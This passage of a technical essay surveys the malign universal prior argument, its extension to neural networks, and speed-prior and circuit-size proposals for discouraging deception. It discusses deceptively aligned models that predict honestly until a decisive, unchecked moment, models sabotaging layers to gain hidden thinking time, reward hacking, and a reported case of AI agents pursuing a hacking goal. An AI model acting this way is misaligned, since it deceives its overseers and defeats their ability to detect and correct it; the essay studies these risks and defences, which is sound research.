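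Christiano replied that the honest hypothesis has the same problem. A rule that reads one particular camera is also one of a vast number of possible output rules, nearly all of which produce rubbish. Swapping 0 and 1 adds one bit to the length of both hypotheses. The agents can succeed without knowing the true rule, as long as some rule they can write messages for is simpler than the rule that reads the camera. They can also write for many rules at once, by encoding the message in star-sized clumps of matter, in the most energetic events in their universe, or in a quadrillion cameras. This answers the objection about the output tape, because only relative weights matter.

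Cohen's other main objection is harder to answer. If it is so useful to concentrate on streams that matter to decision makers, a program could do this directly, without simulating a civilisation. Such a program would get the same saving and would have no reason to deviate. Cohen estimated the costs in bits:

| Step | Cohen's estimate |
|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 |
| The program has not yet started its output | 18 |
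| The agents guess the output channel | 40, later 25 |
| They decide to imitate the important streams | 15 |
| They decide to deviate | 5 |
| Total for the agents | 96, later 81 |
| A direct program for selecting important streams | 30 |

With the later figures, the direct program is 51 bits shorter, so its prior weight is about 2 × 10^15 times as large. In the example above, it would total 430 bits and outweigh both other hypotheses.

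Christiano answered that a program that searches for "important predictors" needs a precise description of one, and that some pattern a civilisation could build as a beacon must be easier to describe than that. Cohen first guessed that the two descriptions were within 8 to 15 bits of each other in length. They did not settle which was shorter, and a difference of that size could decide the outcome either way.

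### Reading a prior that nobody can compute

The agents live in a computable universe, but the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the agents can therefore at best simulate people who use a computable approximation of the prior, not anyone who uses the prior itself.

This leads to two difficulties. First, if the approximation runs many programs, including the one that contains the agents, then the agents are trying to simulate a process that simulates them. Each level of simulation adds delay, so by the time their simulation reaches the moment when the process reads their message, that moment may already have passed for them. Second, people who need answers in practice would favour fast programs, and a program that runs a whole universe before producing its first bit is very slow. On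 this view, the agents can predict practical approximations but can influence only the true prior, which they cannot predict.

One reply is that the agents need only a rough understanding. An expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will choose between its advisers and exploit this, without simulating the government or the other nine experts. It is unclear whether rough knowledge would be enough here, since the agents have to reproduce a long stream of data exactly before they deviate. nostalgebraist accepts that there might be a gap between using the prior and understanding it well enough to control it, but notes that presentations of the argument assume this gap without showing that it exists.

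### Errors and feedback

Solomonoff's bound on the predictor's total error seems to rule out lasting deception. One reviewer of Xu's essay concludes that with enough data, the agents must lose their influence in any computable world.

But the bound does not prevent an error at the decisive moment. In the example, the agents begin with a 20-bit advantage and lose about 10 bits each time they give the actual outcome a probability of only one in a thousand. They can do this twice before the honest hypothesis becomes as probable as theirs, and one such error may be enough if the decision is irreversible.

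The reviewer also points out that the guarantee fails when the predictions influence the world. A world that responds to an uncomputable predictor is uncomputable, so it is not among the predictor's hypotheses. The reviewer therefore expects the malign agents to disappear once theorists have a good account of predictors that are part of the world they predict. Christiano was not convinced, because he thinks the attack needs only an important decision on which the predictor gets no feedback, and agents who can recognise it. He agrees that the malignity would not matter if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe.

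Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, gives another reason for the agents' influence to fade. He calls the universe that uses the prior Predictoria and the attackers' universe Adversaria. A hypothesis on which Adversaria simulates Predictoria and then intervenes must specify the moment of intervention. Few moments have short descriptions; at most about a thousand, for instance, can have one shorter than 10 bits. As such moments pass in Predictoria without an intervention, the simplest versions of the hypothesis are ruled out. The effect is slow, however, because some very late moments also have short descriptions.

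Running more simulations does not by itself add weight. Wyeth quotes an argument by Wei Dai that Adversaria could run a trillion simulations of Predictoria, each with about as much weight as the real one, for a combined advantage of 40 bits. But specifying which of the trillion simulations is meant also takes about 40 bits, which cancels that advantage. Wyeth also denies that a trillion copies multiply the weight by a trillion.

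### Motives and coordination

Agents who could influence the prior might choose not to, because simulating other civilisations takes computing power that they could use for things they value at home. Xu answers that the computing power needed is roughly fixed, while the number of universes they might influence is very large. Christiano adds that if a civilisation is unlikely to make the attempt, its hypothesis needs only a few extra bits. A probability of 1% adds about 7 bits.

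Different civilisations would also want different things, and their influences might cancel out. Xu replies that weight falls exponentially with program length, so the simplest civilisation that cares about a given decision may outweigh all the others. Xu adds that if 100 civilisations have equal weight, each could act with a probability of 1%, so that they seldom interfere with each other and each gets a hundredth of the gains on average. Wyeth doubts that this is easy to arrange, because the civilisations cannot communicate and a civilisation in one computable universe may have difficulty reasoning about all the others.

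Christiano is most uncertain about the agents' motives. In the version he finds most relevant, a system on Earth reasons about what the prior contains without anyone running the programs, so the agents exist only as objects of that reasoning. They have a reason to act only if their choice is suitably connected to what the system concludes about them, which depends on disputed questions in decision theory. Christiano concedes that the argument fails if no agents reason this way. Xu notes a related possibility that everyone might distrust the prior and so not use it, which would leave the agents with nothing to influence.

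### Kosoy's conditions for the attack

Xu treats the problem as partly a quirk of the Solomonoff prior, whose notion of simplicity ignores running time. The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy disagrees in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. She thinks the attack threatens any sufficiently powerful AI that meets three conditions:

- It favours simple explanations.
- It is "cartesian", meaning that its hypotheses are directly about its own observations and actions, as if it stood outside the world.
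- It can reason well enough about which universes produce intelligent life, and what that life would want. Kosoy calls this "metacosmology".

The second condition gives the honest hypothesis a long description. A cartesian learner needs a bridge rule, which links the laws of physics to the learner's stream of observations. The simulators' hypothesis can specify much of this link in fewer bits, because simulators would choose to simulate exactly that stream. Wyeth came to a similar view. Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world, so data from a machine's sensors are surprising under the prior and need explaining.

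Kosoy's remedy is infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of learning without bridge rules. She expects it to remove the malign hypotheses' astronomical advantage, but not the hypotheses themselves. An AI could then refuse to act when its leading hypotheses disagree. Christiano objected that this safeguard only works if the honest hypothesis is within about 30 bits of the malign ones, and that removing bridge rules may not bring it that close. A 30-bit gap means odds of about a billion to one against the honest hypothesis, and with a larger gap its disagreement would hardly affect whether the AI acts.

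### Matolcsi's version without program length

Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the argument does not depend on the Solomonoff prior. He imagines a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. During a dispute with neighbouring aliens, humanity asks the oracle whether its president will approve of the outcome in ten years if humanity goes to war, and if it gives in. The oracle reasons that simulations of an oracle at such a moment take few resources to run, and that they probably outnumber the real cases. It guesses that most simulators have values closer to the aliens', and would show it an approving president if it recommended surrender. It therefore predicts that surrender will turn out better, and humanity gives in.

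The simulators have changed a decision in the real world simply because there are many of them. In the Solomonoff version, their influence comes from short descriptions instead of large numbers.

Matolcsi attributes the problem to two mistakes. First, the oracle may be right to think that it is in a simulation containing only itself, but the people who asked it the question, if they exist, cannot be in such a simulation. Second, they asked only for probabilities, when they should also weigh each possibility by how much their decision would affect if it were true. A decision in the real world may affect a large part of the universe, while one in a simulation that takes little compute affects very little.

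The weakest step is the guess about the simulators' values. Commenters objected that almost any civilisation might want more influence, so the existence of simulators is no evidence about what they want. Matolcsi replied that a little information would be enough, and that all simulators would share an interest in our handing power to an AI that serves them. But he thinks this probably doesn't matter in the real world, at least in the medium term. Wyeth also guesses that the prior is not malign in practice, and Christiano thinks the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases.

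### What each premise depends on

| Premise | Depends on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short programs simulate universes with intelligent agents | Program length and unlimited computation | The prior must favour short programs and let them run for as long as evolution takes |
| The agents can guess where a program would read | Program length | They look for places with short descriptions |
| Some agents want to influence other universes | Neither | This is a claim about motives |
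| The agents can find important decisions and reproduce the data | Unlimited computation | They may have to simulate many other universes in detail |
| They predict correctly, then deviate when it matters | Neither | They need only recognise a decision on which feedback is absent or too late |
| Their programs outweigh the honest hypothesis | Program length | The comparison is a count of bits, although Matolcsi's version counts simulations instead |

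## Whether the malign-prior argument applies to neural networks

People often conflate two dangers when they apply the malign-prior argument to neural networks. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes the first, in which agents living in a simulated universe influence predictions. A network lacks the computation to simulate such a universe, although outside agents could still influence a model that reasons about them. The second danger, which doesn't require a simulated universe, is that training produces a goal-directed process inside the network that predicts well because doing so serves its own goals. Replacing program length with λ doesn't remove this danger, but nobody has shown that λ favours it either.

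### A network is too small to run a universe

Solomonoff's programs can run for any length of time, whereas a network does a fixed amount of computation for each output. For a transformer, this is roughly two arithmetic operations per weight. Suppose a transformer with a billion weights used all its computation to run Conway's Game of Life, the grid world that Xu used as a simple universe. At ten operations per cell, it could advance a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells by about 200 steps for each token (a word or piece of a word). This is an overestimate, because the computation has to pass through a few dozen layers in sequence. A civilisation would need a far larger grid and far more steps.

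The honest hypothesis has the same problem, since in Solomonoff's setting it was a simulation of our own universe. In the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Bushnaq defended a version of Solomonoff induction with a time limit. Another commenter replied that a time limit usually rules out our universe as a hypothesis, because simulating physics takes so much computation. The search then settles on any program that predicts well within the limit, and this program may itself be an efficient learning algorithm.

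In a network, both the honest and the strategic candidates must be compact predictors that training has built from regularities in the data. Comparing the description lengths of two universes no longer shows which candidate is favored, because the network cannot simulate either universe.

### Running a model for many steps

A model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back can do much more computation. Li and Wang proved that a transformer used this way can simulate any Turing machine if its context window is large enough. But writing out every cell of the million-cell grid takes a million tokens per step. A million steps would take 10^12 tokens, or more than 30 years at 1,000 tokens a second. Training would favour such a computation only if it predicted the data better than methods that need less computation.

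Reasoning about other universes takes much less computation than simulating them. In a few thousand tokens, a model can consider what simulators might want and whether it is in a simulation itself. Kosoy's conditions for the attack require only this kind of reasoning, which was enough to mislead Matolcsi's imagined oracle. Outside agents could therefore influence a network if it accepted an argument about them and changed its predictions as a result. Whether a network would do so depends on the beliefs it has learned, and nobody in these discussions cites a trained model that has done it.

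### What changes for a process inside the network

A process inside a network has an easier task than the simulated agents. It receives the real context as input and only has to continue it. The training text also contains plenty of information about which decisions people consider important.

Deviating also carries a smaller penalty for a process inside a neural network than for the simulated agents. The agents lose posterior weight with each false prediction, but a network's weights usually stay fixed after training, so a false prediction has no effect on the process that made it unless someone notices and retrains the model.

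A malign motive is harder to explain in a neural network than in the Solomonoff prior. The Solomonoff prior includes all computable universes, and for almost any goal, one of them presumably contains a civilisation that has it. The only question is how many bits it takes to specify that civilisation. A network contains only what initialisation and training put there, so applying the argument to networks requires explaining why a predictor would acquire a goal that extends beyond its next prediction.

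### The difference in λ

In a network, the difference in the learning coefficient λ between the strategic and honest regions takes the place of the malign program's fixed advantage in bits. If both regions fit the data equally well, the posterior increasingly favors the one with the lower λ as the data accumulate.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) applies the trade-off between loss and λ to alignment. With limited data, a Bayesian learner may prefer a simple, misaligned solution to a complex, aligned one that fits better. The paper cites an experiment in which Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on regression problems. The transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ and later settled on a memorising solution with a higher one. One would expect the same order from a Bayesian learner as it receives more data.

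But the misaligned solution in this argument is a shortcut, such as a heuristic that follows a long specification on most inputs and gets the unusual cases wrong. It doesn't need to plan anything. A strategic predictor fits the training data as well as an honest one, so it gains nothing from this trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. For its region to win, several things would have to be true:

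1. The goal-directed machinery would have to save more than it costs. A planner added to a complete honest predictor raises λ if the training loss depends on the planner's weights. The planner must therefore replace something, such as thousands of separately learned rules. If it added 50 to λ and made rules worth 60 unnecessary, the region would gain about 300 bits at a billion examples.
2. An honest predictor must not be able to make the same saving. A general procedure for deciding what to attend to might replace the same rules without having any further goal. This is Cohen's objection about the direct program, applied to networks.
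3. The constant factors must not cancel the advantage at realistic amounts of data.
4. Gradient descent must be able to reach the region.

(λ also charges nothing for a mechanism that never affects the training loss, so it cannot distinguish two predictors that differ only in such a mechanism.)

Nobody has computed the λ of a strategic predictor. The estimators need a trained network to start from, and there is no agreed example of a strategic one. Researchers could train a network to behave strategically and measure its λ, but that would describe only one implementation, which may be far from the most degenerate one. Current estimates are also too crude for the comparison. For a model with a billion weights, Ji and colleagues found no sampler setting at which the estimate settled on a definite value.

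### One network instead of a mixture

Solomonoff's predictor averages over all programs, so malign hypotheses with 1% of the posterior weight can shift a probability by at most one percentage point. Training a neural network returns a single parameter setting rather than an average. If training worked like a random draw from a posterior that gave strategic predictors 1% of the weight, 99 out of 100 networks would be honest, and a strategic predictor would control every output of the other one.

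In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Cohen proposed a safeguard based on disagreement between hypotheses. His learner imitates a human and keeps a set of the most probable models of that person. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it, and asks the human with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 30% and 70%. The learner then takes the first action 30% of the time, takes the second 10% of the time, and asks 60% of the time. A malign model may predict perfectly for years, but when it deviates, the true model disagrees and the learner is likely to ask. This works only if the true model has some prior weight and stays in the set.

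Christiano worried about the number of questions, which in the worst case is proportional to one over the prior weight of the true model. That weight might be below 2^(−10^14) for a model of a human. Kosoy answered with a scheme for yes-or-no predictions about a person who behaves deterministically. Let ε be an upper bound on the total weight of malign hypotheses, and δ a lower bound on the weight of the true hypothesis.

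1. Discard every hypothesis with a weight below δ.
2. Add up the weights of the remaining hypotheses behind each answer.
3. If one answer leads by more than ε, or no hypothesis supports the other, give that answer. Malign hypotheses alone cannot produce so large a lead.
4. Otherwise ask the human, and discard the hypotheses that were wrong.

While the remaining weight is well above ε, each question removes about half of it, so this phase takes at most about log₂(1/ε) questions. After that, only about ε/δ hypotheses are left, and each question removes at least one. If ε is 2^(−20) and δ is 2^(−30), the learner asks roughly 1,000 questions.

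Christiano accepted this analysis but thought that ε/δ might well be 2^100 or more, which would make the scheme useless. If the models are a trillion bits long, the ratio would be that large even if the honest model were longer than the treacherous one by only one part in ten billion. Cohen guessed that the honest model was shorter, because a treacherous model must compute the truth and also determine when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a part can take longer to describe than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and run it. The same question is open for λ, where one would compare constrained directions instead of bits.

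They also disagreed about whether efficient learners keep several hypotheses. Christiano thinks searching for a network resembles searching for the single most probable hypothesis, and that efficient algorithms will probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Running enough hypotheses to include the true one could then multiply the computation needed for each prediction by ε/δ.

The error bound is also weaker when a learner predicts with a single hypothesis at a time. If the truth has a prior weight of 1/1,000, a mixture loses at most about 10 bits more than the truth in total. A learner that uses only its most probable hypothesis could make up to 999 mistakes, one for each wrong hypothesis ranked above the truth. Cohen thought this worst case unrealistic because early data would rule out most of the wrong hypotheses together.

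Kosoy argued that efficient algorithms can probably consider several hypotheses, because the malign hypothesis is an efficient algorithm that considers at least its own universe and the one it is attacking. Kosoy suggested imitating this by training networks from different random starts, or by training a second network to make the opposite prediction and comparing how hard the two were to train. Christiano asked whether anyone knew how to write such an algorithm. The malign hypothesis has to consider only a few hypotheses, whereas a safe learner must search enough of them to include the true one.

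Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the term "inner alignment" for the problem of models that learn goals of their own, first objected that Cohen had simply assumed this problem would not occur. He withdrew the objection after Rohin Shah explained that the Bayesian updating represented the training process, not the trained model. But he still expected developers to use local search, which takes less compute and finds only the model that is easiest to reach. He added that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, so an ensemble may not contain an independent honest model.

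Ordinary training fits Christiano's and Hubinger's description better, since it produces one set of weights. Cohen replied that a single network could still compare several models of the world while computing one answer. That would bring back a kind of mixture, but no theorem guarantees the honest model a share of it.

### Christiano's restatement for learned priors

In 2020 Christiano restated the worry in a form that applies to networks, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* examines this version. Fitting a network to data implicitly uses a prior that nobody chose and that differs from people's considered beliefs. Under such a prior, a good predictor can be either a direct model of the world or an agent that works out a better prior and uses it to learn about the world. For example, the agent can reason in advance that it should concentrate on hypotheses that explain its own existence and in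 which its choices matter. If specifying the agent takes fewer bits than its better prior saves, the original prior favours the agent over the direct model.

In this version, the agent's advantage is better inference, so the argument doesn't depend on another universe. Christiano worried that the agent's prior might work well for simple questions but badly for the harder ones that people care about, which would put aligned systems at a disadvantage. He also worried that the agent might predict well only while someone can check its predictions. He said it was unclear how serious either problem was in practice.

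The argument depends on whether a learner inside a learner is shorter to specify than the program it would find. Bushnaq doubted this in the exchange about time limits, because a general learner that finds and runs a program is almost never the shortest way to implement that program. The other commenter replied that a description of a moderately complex world can easily be longer than a description of a learner. Networks can acquire general methods of inference. Those that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained predict new sequences without any change to their weights. But such a method doesn't need a goal beyond prediction, so its existence supports only half of Christiano's argument.

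Christiano's remedy was to give the system a better prior from the start, so that an agent inside it would have nothing to improve. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a simplified version. Suppose people have labelled pictures of animals outdoors and want labels for pictures taken indoors.

1. Search for a text Z that contains background knowledge, such as descriptions of each animal.
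2. Ask people how plausible Z is, and what label they would give a picture if Z were true. Train a network to predict their labels, using both outdoor and indoor pictures.
3. Choose the Z that does best on plausibility and on the known labels together.
4. Use the network with this Z to label the indoor pictures.

A text that defines a cow as "whatever stands on grass" might fit the outdoor pictures, but people would find it implausible. Generalising from outdoor to indoor pictures therefore relies on human judgement instead of the network's bias. The network only has to generalise to more pictures of the kinds in its training data.

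This doesn't exclude rare, deliberate errors. A commenter imagined a network that trains on N answers, then gives 10N more, and makes a catastrophic error with probability 1/(10N) on each answer. It has about a 90% chance of making no errors in training and a 63% chance of making at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method would need a separate defence against such failures. Finding Z may also be much harder than training a network directly. *Imitative Generalisation* calls the method "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

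### Goal-directed processes that training builds

Limits on size and running time don't exclude a compact process with a goal. The known error bounds don't exclude one either, because a strategic process, like the simulated agents, could still choose when to make its errors. In the exchange with Bushnaq, the other commenter offered to "maybe pay $400" for an explanation of how error bounds could rule out such processes.

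That leaves open whether training would produce one. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that it probably would not, at least in systems trained only to imitate people. In response to the danger from outside agents, they repeat Cohen's point about the direct program and add that if the agents' hypothesis were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives.

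Cohen and Hutter answer the inside danger by considering a subroutine that decides where the network directs its attention. To choose well, the subroutine needs a model of what its choices do. They might affect only the computation up to the next prediction, or they might also affect the Earth through the computer that runs the network. Both models fit the subroutine's experience, but the second needs extra rules for an effect the subroutine has never observed. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect it to learn the first model, which gives it no reason to seize power or preserve itself for later. They also argue that if a scheming subroutine does nothing in training except approve an honest imitation, training will tend to replace it with a constant "yes".

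The first argument appeals to simplicity, and nobody has shown that λ ranks the two models as simplicity does. The second depends on the network's architecture, and Cohen and Hutter say it is not a knockdown argument. They also exclude agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan over the long term, which they consider a serious extinction risk.

That exclusion matters for current systems. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive base model. The paper shows that this penalty is an unreliable safeguard if the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person. In unfamiliar situations, such a predictor still gives some probability to actions the person would never take, and the agent can exploit this even if none of the predictor's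 hypotheses is strategic.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proves that, in reinforcement learning, the learning coefficient λ governs how a Bayesian learner's posterior concentrates on different policies, or ways of choosing actions. With limited data, the learner may prefer a simple policy that earns less reward to a complex one that earns more. The paper connects this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, but leaves open how closely gradient descent follows the same rule. The result gives a reason to expect crude policies, but expecting a policy that hides its goal during training would require a separate argument.

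The malign-prior argument concerns a goal that is stored in a model's weights and already explains the model's good predictions during training. In July 2026, according to Levine, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, after another AI agent supplied it. This is evidence that trained models can pursue harmful goals that no human gave them. It is not evidence of a goal stored in the weights, because the agents got the goal from their input, and investigators could read their plans in the transcripts.

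## Speed priors: charging a hypothesis for its running time

The Solomonoff prior does not penalize running time, so a short program can simulate a whole universe without losing prior weight. A speed prior adds a penalty for running time. Schmidhuber (2002) proposed the original version in *The Speed Prior* as a computable alternative. Alignment researchers later hoped that such a penalty would also discourage deception.

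### Two exchange rates between length and time

Let ℓ(p) be the length of a program p in bits, and t the number of steps it takes to print the data. The usual way to combine them is

cost = ℓ(p) + log₂ t

so doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit of length. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, turn this cost directly into a prior:

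S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

The sum runs over all programs that print x.

The Solomonoff prior favours a 100-bit program that takes a billion steps over a 120-bit program that takes a thousand by about a million to one. This speed prior adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length, which is about 29.90 bits for the first program and 9.97 for the second. The totals are 129.90 and 129.97 bits, so it favours the shorter program by only 1.05 to 1.

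Under Schmidhuber's prior, the shorter program in this pair keeps its advantage of a million to one. The prior comes from a procedure that runs programs in phases. In phase i, every program of length ℓ ≤ i runs for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, and each program that finishes adds 2^(−i) × 2^(−ℓ) to the weight of its output. Both programs first finish in phase 130, but the factor 2^(−ℓ) still penalizes the longer one. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's weights equal 2^(−2ℓ)/t up to a constant factor. A program that is ten bits longer must therefore run about a million times as fast to receive the same weight, compared with about a thousand times under their own variant.

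### Which guarantees survive, and at what cost

Suppose that some procedure can calculate the true process's probabilities, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length). Filan and colleagues prove that their predictor's expected loss then exceeds that of a predictor who knows the process by at most

2D + 2√(LD)

where L is the informed predictor's loss and D grows like the logarithm of the number of symbols, n. For a sequence without randomness, L is zero and the predictor makes at most 2D errors.

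If a 1,000-bit program prints n symbols in n² steps, D is at most 693 + 2 log n. The limit on errors is about 1,442 after a million symbols and 1,497 after a trillion, while Solomonoff's corresponding limit would stay at 1,386. In general, a running time of n^k steps adds k log n to the bound on D. This term has the same form as the λ log n in Watanabe's free energy formula, but k measures running time instead of degeneracy.

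Schmidhuber's prior has a similar guarantee for sequences without randomness. Random data are harder because a program that reproduces them must contain the random bits, and this prior penalizes each of those bits twice. The known bound can then grow in proportion to the amount of data, which makes it useless. Filan and colleagues leave open whether the predictor actually predicts badly.

These priors are computable but hardly practical. The known algorithms for approximating them to a fixed accuracy take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. An argument like Putnam's shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either one. If such an algorithm existed, a fast program could use it to make the predictor wrong every time, which would contradict the bound of logarithmically many errors. On sequences that a fast program can print, Schmidhuber's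 prior takes only polynomial time to approximate, while the known method for the variant still takes exponential time.

### Simulated universes under a time charge

In the earlier example of a malign prior, the honest program was 500 bits long and the agents' program was 480. The agents must evolve in their own universe and then work out our history from there. If this takes a million times as many steps as simulating our universe directly, the running-time penalty cancels their 20-bit advantage.

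A speed prior also introduces a new competitor, a fast predictor that simulates no universe. If the agents' program needs 10^40 steps, its running time adds 133 bits, for a total of 613. But a fast predictor that stores a great deal about streets, weather and people might be millions of bits long, so the agents' program would still have more weight. A penalty of one bit per doubling of running time is small compared with this difference in length. Reliably excluding simulated universes requires a steeper penalty or a cap on the number of steps, like the one in Bushnaq's bounded learner.

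### The time it takes to work out a goal

A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve a different goal later. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger explains why penalizing running time might prevent deceptive alignment. Like an honest model, a deceptive one has to plan how to do the task, but it must also spend time working out that doing the task serves its own goal.

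Shavit (2022), in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, compares three kinds of program:

| Program | What it stores | What it works out each time | Compared with the honest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | The training objective, or a close proxy | How to achieve it | – |
| Fast deceptive | The proxy, a different goal, and a test for whether training is over | The result of the test, then how to achieve the goal that applies | Longer and slightly slower |
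| Simple deceptive | The simplest possible goal | That it must pass training, what training rewards, and how to achieve that | Shorter but slower |

The fast deceptive program is both longer and slower than the honest one, so a speed prior favors the honest one. Whether it also favors the honest program over the simple deceptive one depends on how length trades off against time. Shavit expects that storing a fact usually carries a smaller penalty than rediscovering it, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates. As evidence, Shavit points to chess programs, where a few years of better heuristics are equivalent to an exponential increase in computing power.

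The logarithmic rate is unlikely to be enough. Suppose that an honest program stores the training objective, which takes 1,000 bits, while a deceptive program works it out and runs 1,000 times as slowly. The time penalty adds only about 10 bits to the deceptive program, so it still wins by 990 bits. At this rate, the honest program wins only if working out the objective multiplies the running time by more than 2^1,000. Shavit's argument therefore requires a much steeper penalty, and Shavit leaves the right rate to experiment.

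Shavit's practical proposal avoids choosing a rate by limiting how many times a network can run before it acts. The limit starts very low and rises only if the network cannot learn the task. The honest program should succeed first, since the simple deceptive one needs extra time to reach the same answer.

Such a cap still leaves a model spare time on easy inputs. Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, recommends penalizing average computation instead. Suppose that four tasks need 10, 20, 40 and 100 steps. A model that spends 30 extra steps scheming on each of the first three stays within a cap of 100, but its average rises from 42.5 to 65 steps. One way to penalize the average is to attach an output to every layer and reward the network for answering early. But Colognese warns that an already deceptive model could sabotage its early layers to get more time to think.

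Memory weakens any of these speed penalties. Hubinger points out that a model can store its conclusion about what training rewards, and then spend time only on looking it up. Shavit agrees that if a network's memory lasts from one task to the next, there may be no effective speed penalty. Shavit also limits the argument to what the prior favours, since a model might still acquire a bad goal early in training and then protect it.

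One commenter on Shavit's post doubted that training produces a general planner that can be given different goals. Shavit replied that goals spread across many heuristics would take up even more space, which would strengthen the case against a model that has to store two sets of goals.

Christiano, Xu and Ajeya Cotra had also suggested penalising running time when training a reporter, a system that answers questions about what a model knows. An honest reporter translates the model's knowledge directly, while a bad one answers with what a human would believe. The bad reporter may take more computation, because it has to reason through the human's whole picture of the world for each question. Hubinger is sceptical, because the direct translation could take so much longer to describe that its shorter running time would not matter.

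### Lookup tables and other shortcuts

A prior that penalised only running time would favour a lookup table of the training answers, which gives no useful answer to a new question. Another commenter on Shavit's post expected such a prior to produce a search tree containing only the training data. As Hubinger notes, running time alone doesn't define a probability distribution over Turing machines, so some penalty for length is also necessary.

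The problem depends on how one measures time. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* observed that in a logic circuit, a lookup table with n entries needs a depth of about log n. A rule such as "output the last bit of the input" needs only constant depth, so a penalty on depth favours the rule over the table.

Penalising length as well as running time doesn't remove every shortcut. Hubinger imagines a model of balls bouncing in a box, trained on data in which balls mostly hit their neighbours. The shortest program checks every pair for collisions. With 1,000 balls that is 499,500 pairs, while checking ten neighbours per ball takes 5,000. A strong penalty on running time favours the second method, which fails once the balls mix. Training data that included enough mixing would correct this.

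Hubinger also cites double descent, in which networks generalise worst at roughly the smallest size that fits the data. A speed prior that treats a network's size as its running time would select networks of about that size. Depth may be a better measure of running time, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. A penalty on depth might then reduce accuracy only slightly.

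Schmidhuber, in remarks published by Serious Science, proposes assuming that the program that generates our universe's history was drawn from the speed prior. Hubinger thinks modern physics counts against a speed prior, because quantum mechanics is short to write down but very slow to simulate, and there is no sign of computational shortcuts in nature. He allows that brains and other things that evolved to save energy may be exceptions.

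*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews these arguments and warns that many lack formal proofs. It adds that it is unclear how directly these notions of speed, which come from Turing machines and circuits, apply to neural networks.

### What λ charges for

A feedforward network performs the same number of operations whatever its weights are, so running time cannot differ between the hypotheses that λ compares. The architecture sets a hard limit on running time, and there is no separate time penalty below that limit. Filan and colleagues describe a similar limitation in an older predictor by Vovk, which runs in polynomial time but needs a time limit fixed in advance and cannot handle processes that need more time.

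Extra steps can still raise λ indirectly. If each layer has its own weights, a calculation that uses ten layers usually constrains more weights than one that uses three and leaves the rest unused.

This indirect penalty disappears when layers share their weights. In the earlier chain of r layers that share one weight w, if the correct output is x, then K = (w^r − 1)². Near w = 1 this is about r²(w − 1)², so λ is 1/2 for every r. However, K is below ε only if w is within about √ε/r of 1. Doubling the number of layers therefore halves the volume, which is a penalty of one bit, as in the speed prior. But λ doesn't include this bit, because it comes from the constant factor in the volume law. If the correct output is zero, as in the earlier example, adding layers lowers λ.

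Error correction can favor slower programs even more. As Murfet points out in *Simple versus Short*, a majority vote on a noisy Turing machine takes extra execution time. In the earlier example with 100 instructions, voting lowered their contribution to λ from 50 to at most 25, which saves about 500 bits at a million examples if the voting code itself cannot fail. The speed prior's penalty for tripling the time would be only log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits.

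The trick does not carry over directly to networks. The noisy machine has a new chance to read an instruction correctly each time, whereas a network that reuses a slightly wrong weight repeats the same error. Correcting that error takes copies of the calculation that use separate weights. Murfet suggests a possible example in "backup heads", which are attention heads in a transformer that take over when researchers disable another head. They run within the same forward pass, so they use more weights but no more time. Murfet adds that nobody knows whether training favours error correction.

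### How tight the limit is

The limit on a single pass applies only to steps that must run in sequence. A Turing machine needs about a billion steps to find the parity of a billion bits, but a network that combines the bits two at a time needs only 30 stages. Some calculations can't be sped up this way. If a transformer with 100 layers did one step per layer, it would complete only a tenth of the 1,000-step program from the first example.

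Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. In the more efficient of Li and Wang's constructions, the number of tokens grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. At one token per step and 1,000 tokens a second, the 1,000-step program would take one second and the billion-step program nearly 12 days. Running time then limits what a model can do mainly because longer runs cost more.

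When a model writes out its steps, its running time can vary with its weights, but λ has no term for running time. Two weight settings that reach equally good answers, one after 100 tokens and the other after 10,000, may have the same λ. Developers who want to penalize running time must therefore do so in the training objective, for instance with a penalty on the number of tokens. This would be an average penalty of the kind Colognese recommends, but it would not cover reasoning that a model does within a forward pass without writing it down. Colognese notes that wider networks can do more work in parallel, so a penalty on sequential steps could miss parallel processes devoted to deception.

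## Minimal circuits: whether the smallest solution can be deceptive

Unlike a count of sequential steps, circuit complexity counts every operation, including those that a network does in parallel. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which computes the AND, OR or NOT of one or two bits. The circuit complexity of a function is the number of gates in its minimal circuit, the smallest one that computes it. Some alignment researchers hoped that minimal circuits would have no gates to spare for deception.

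### What a gate count charges for

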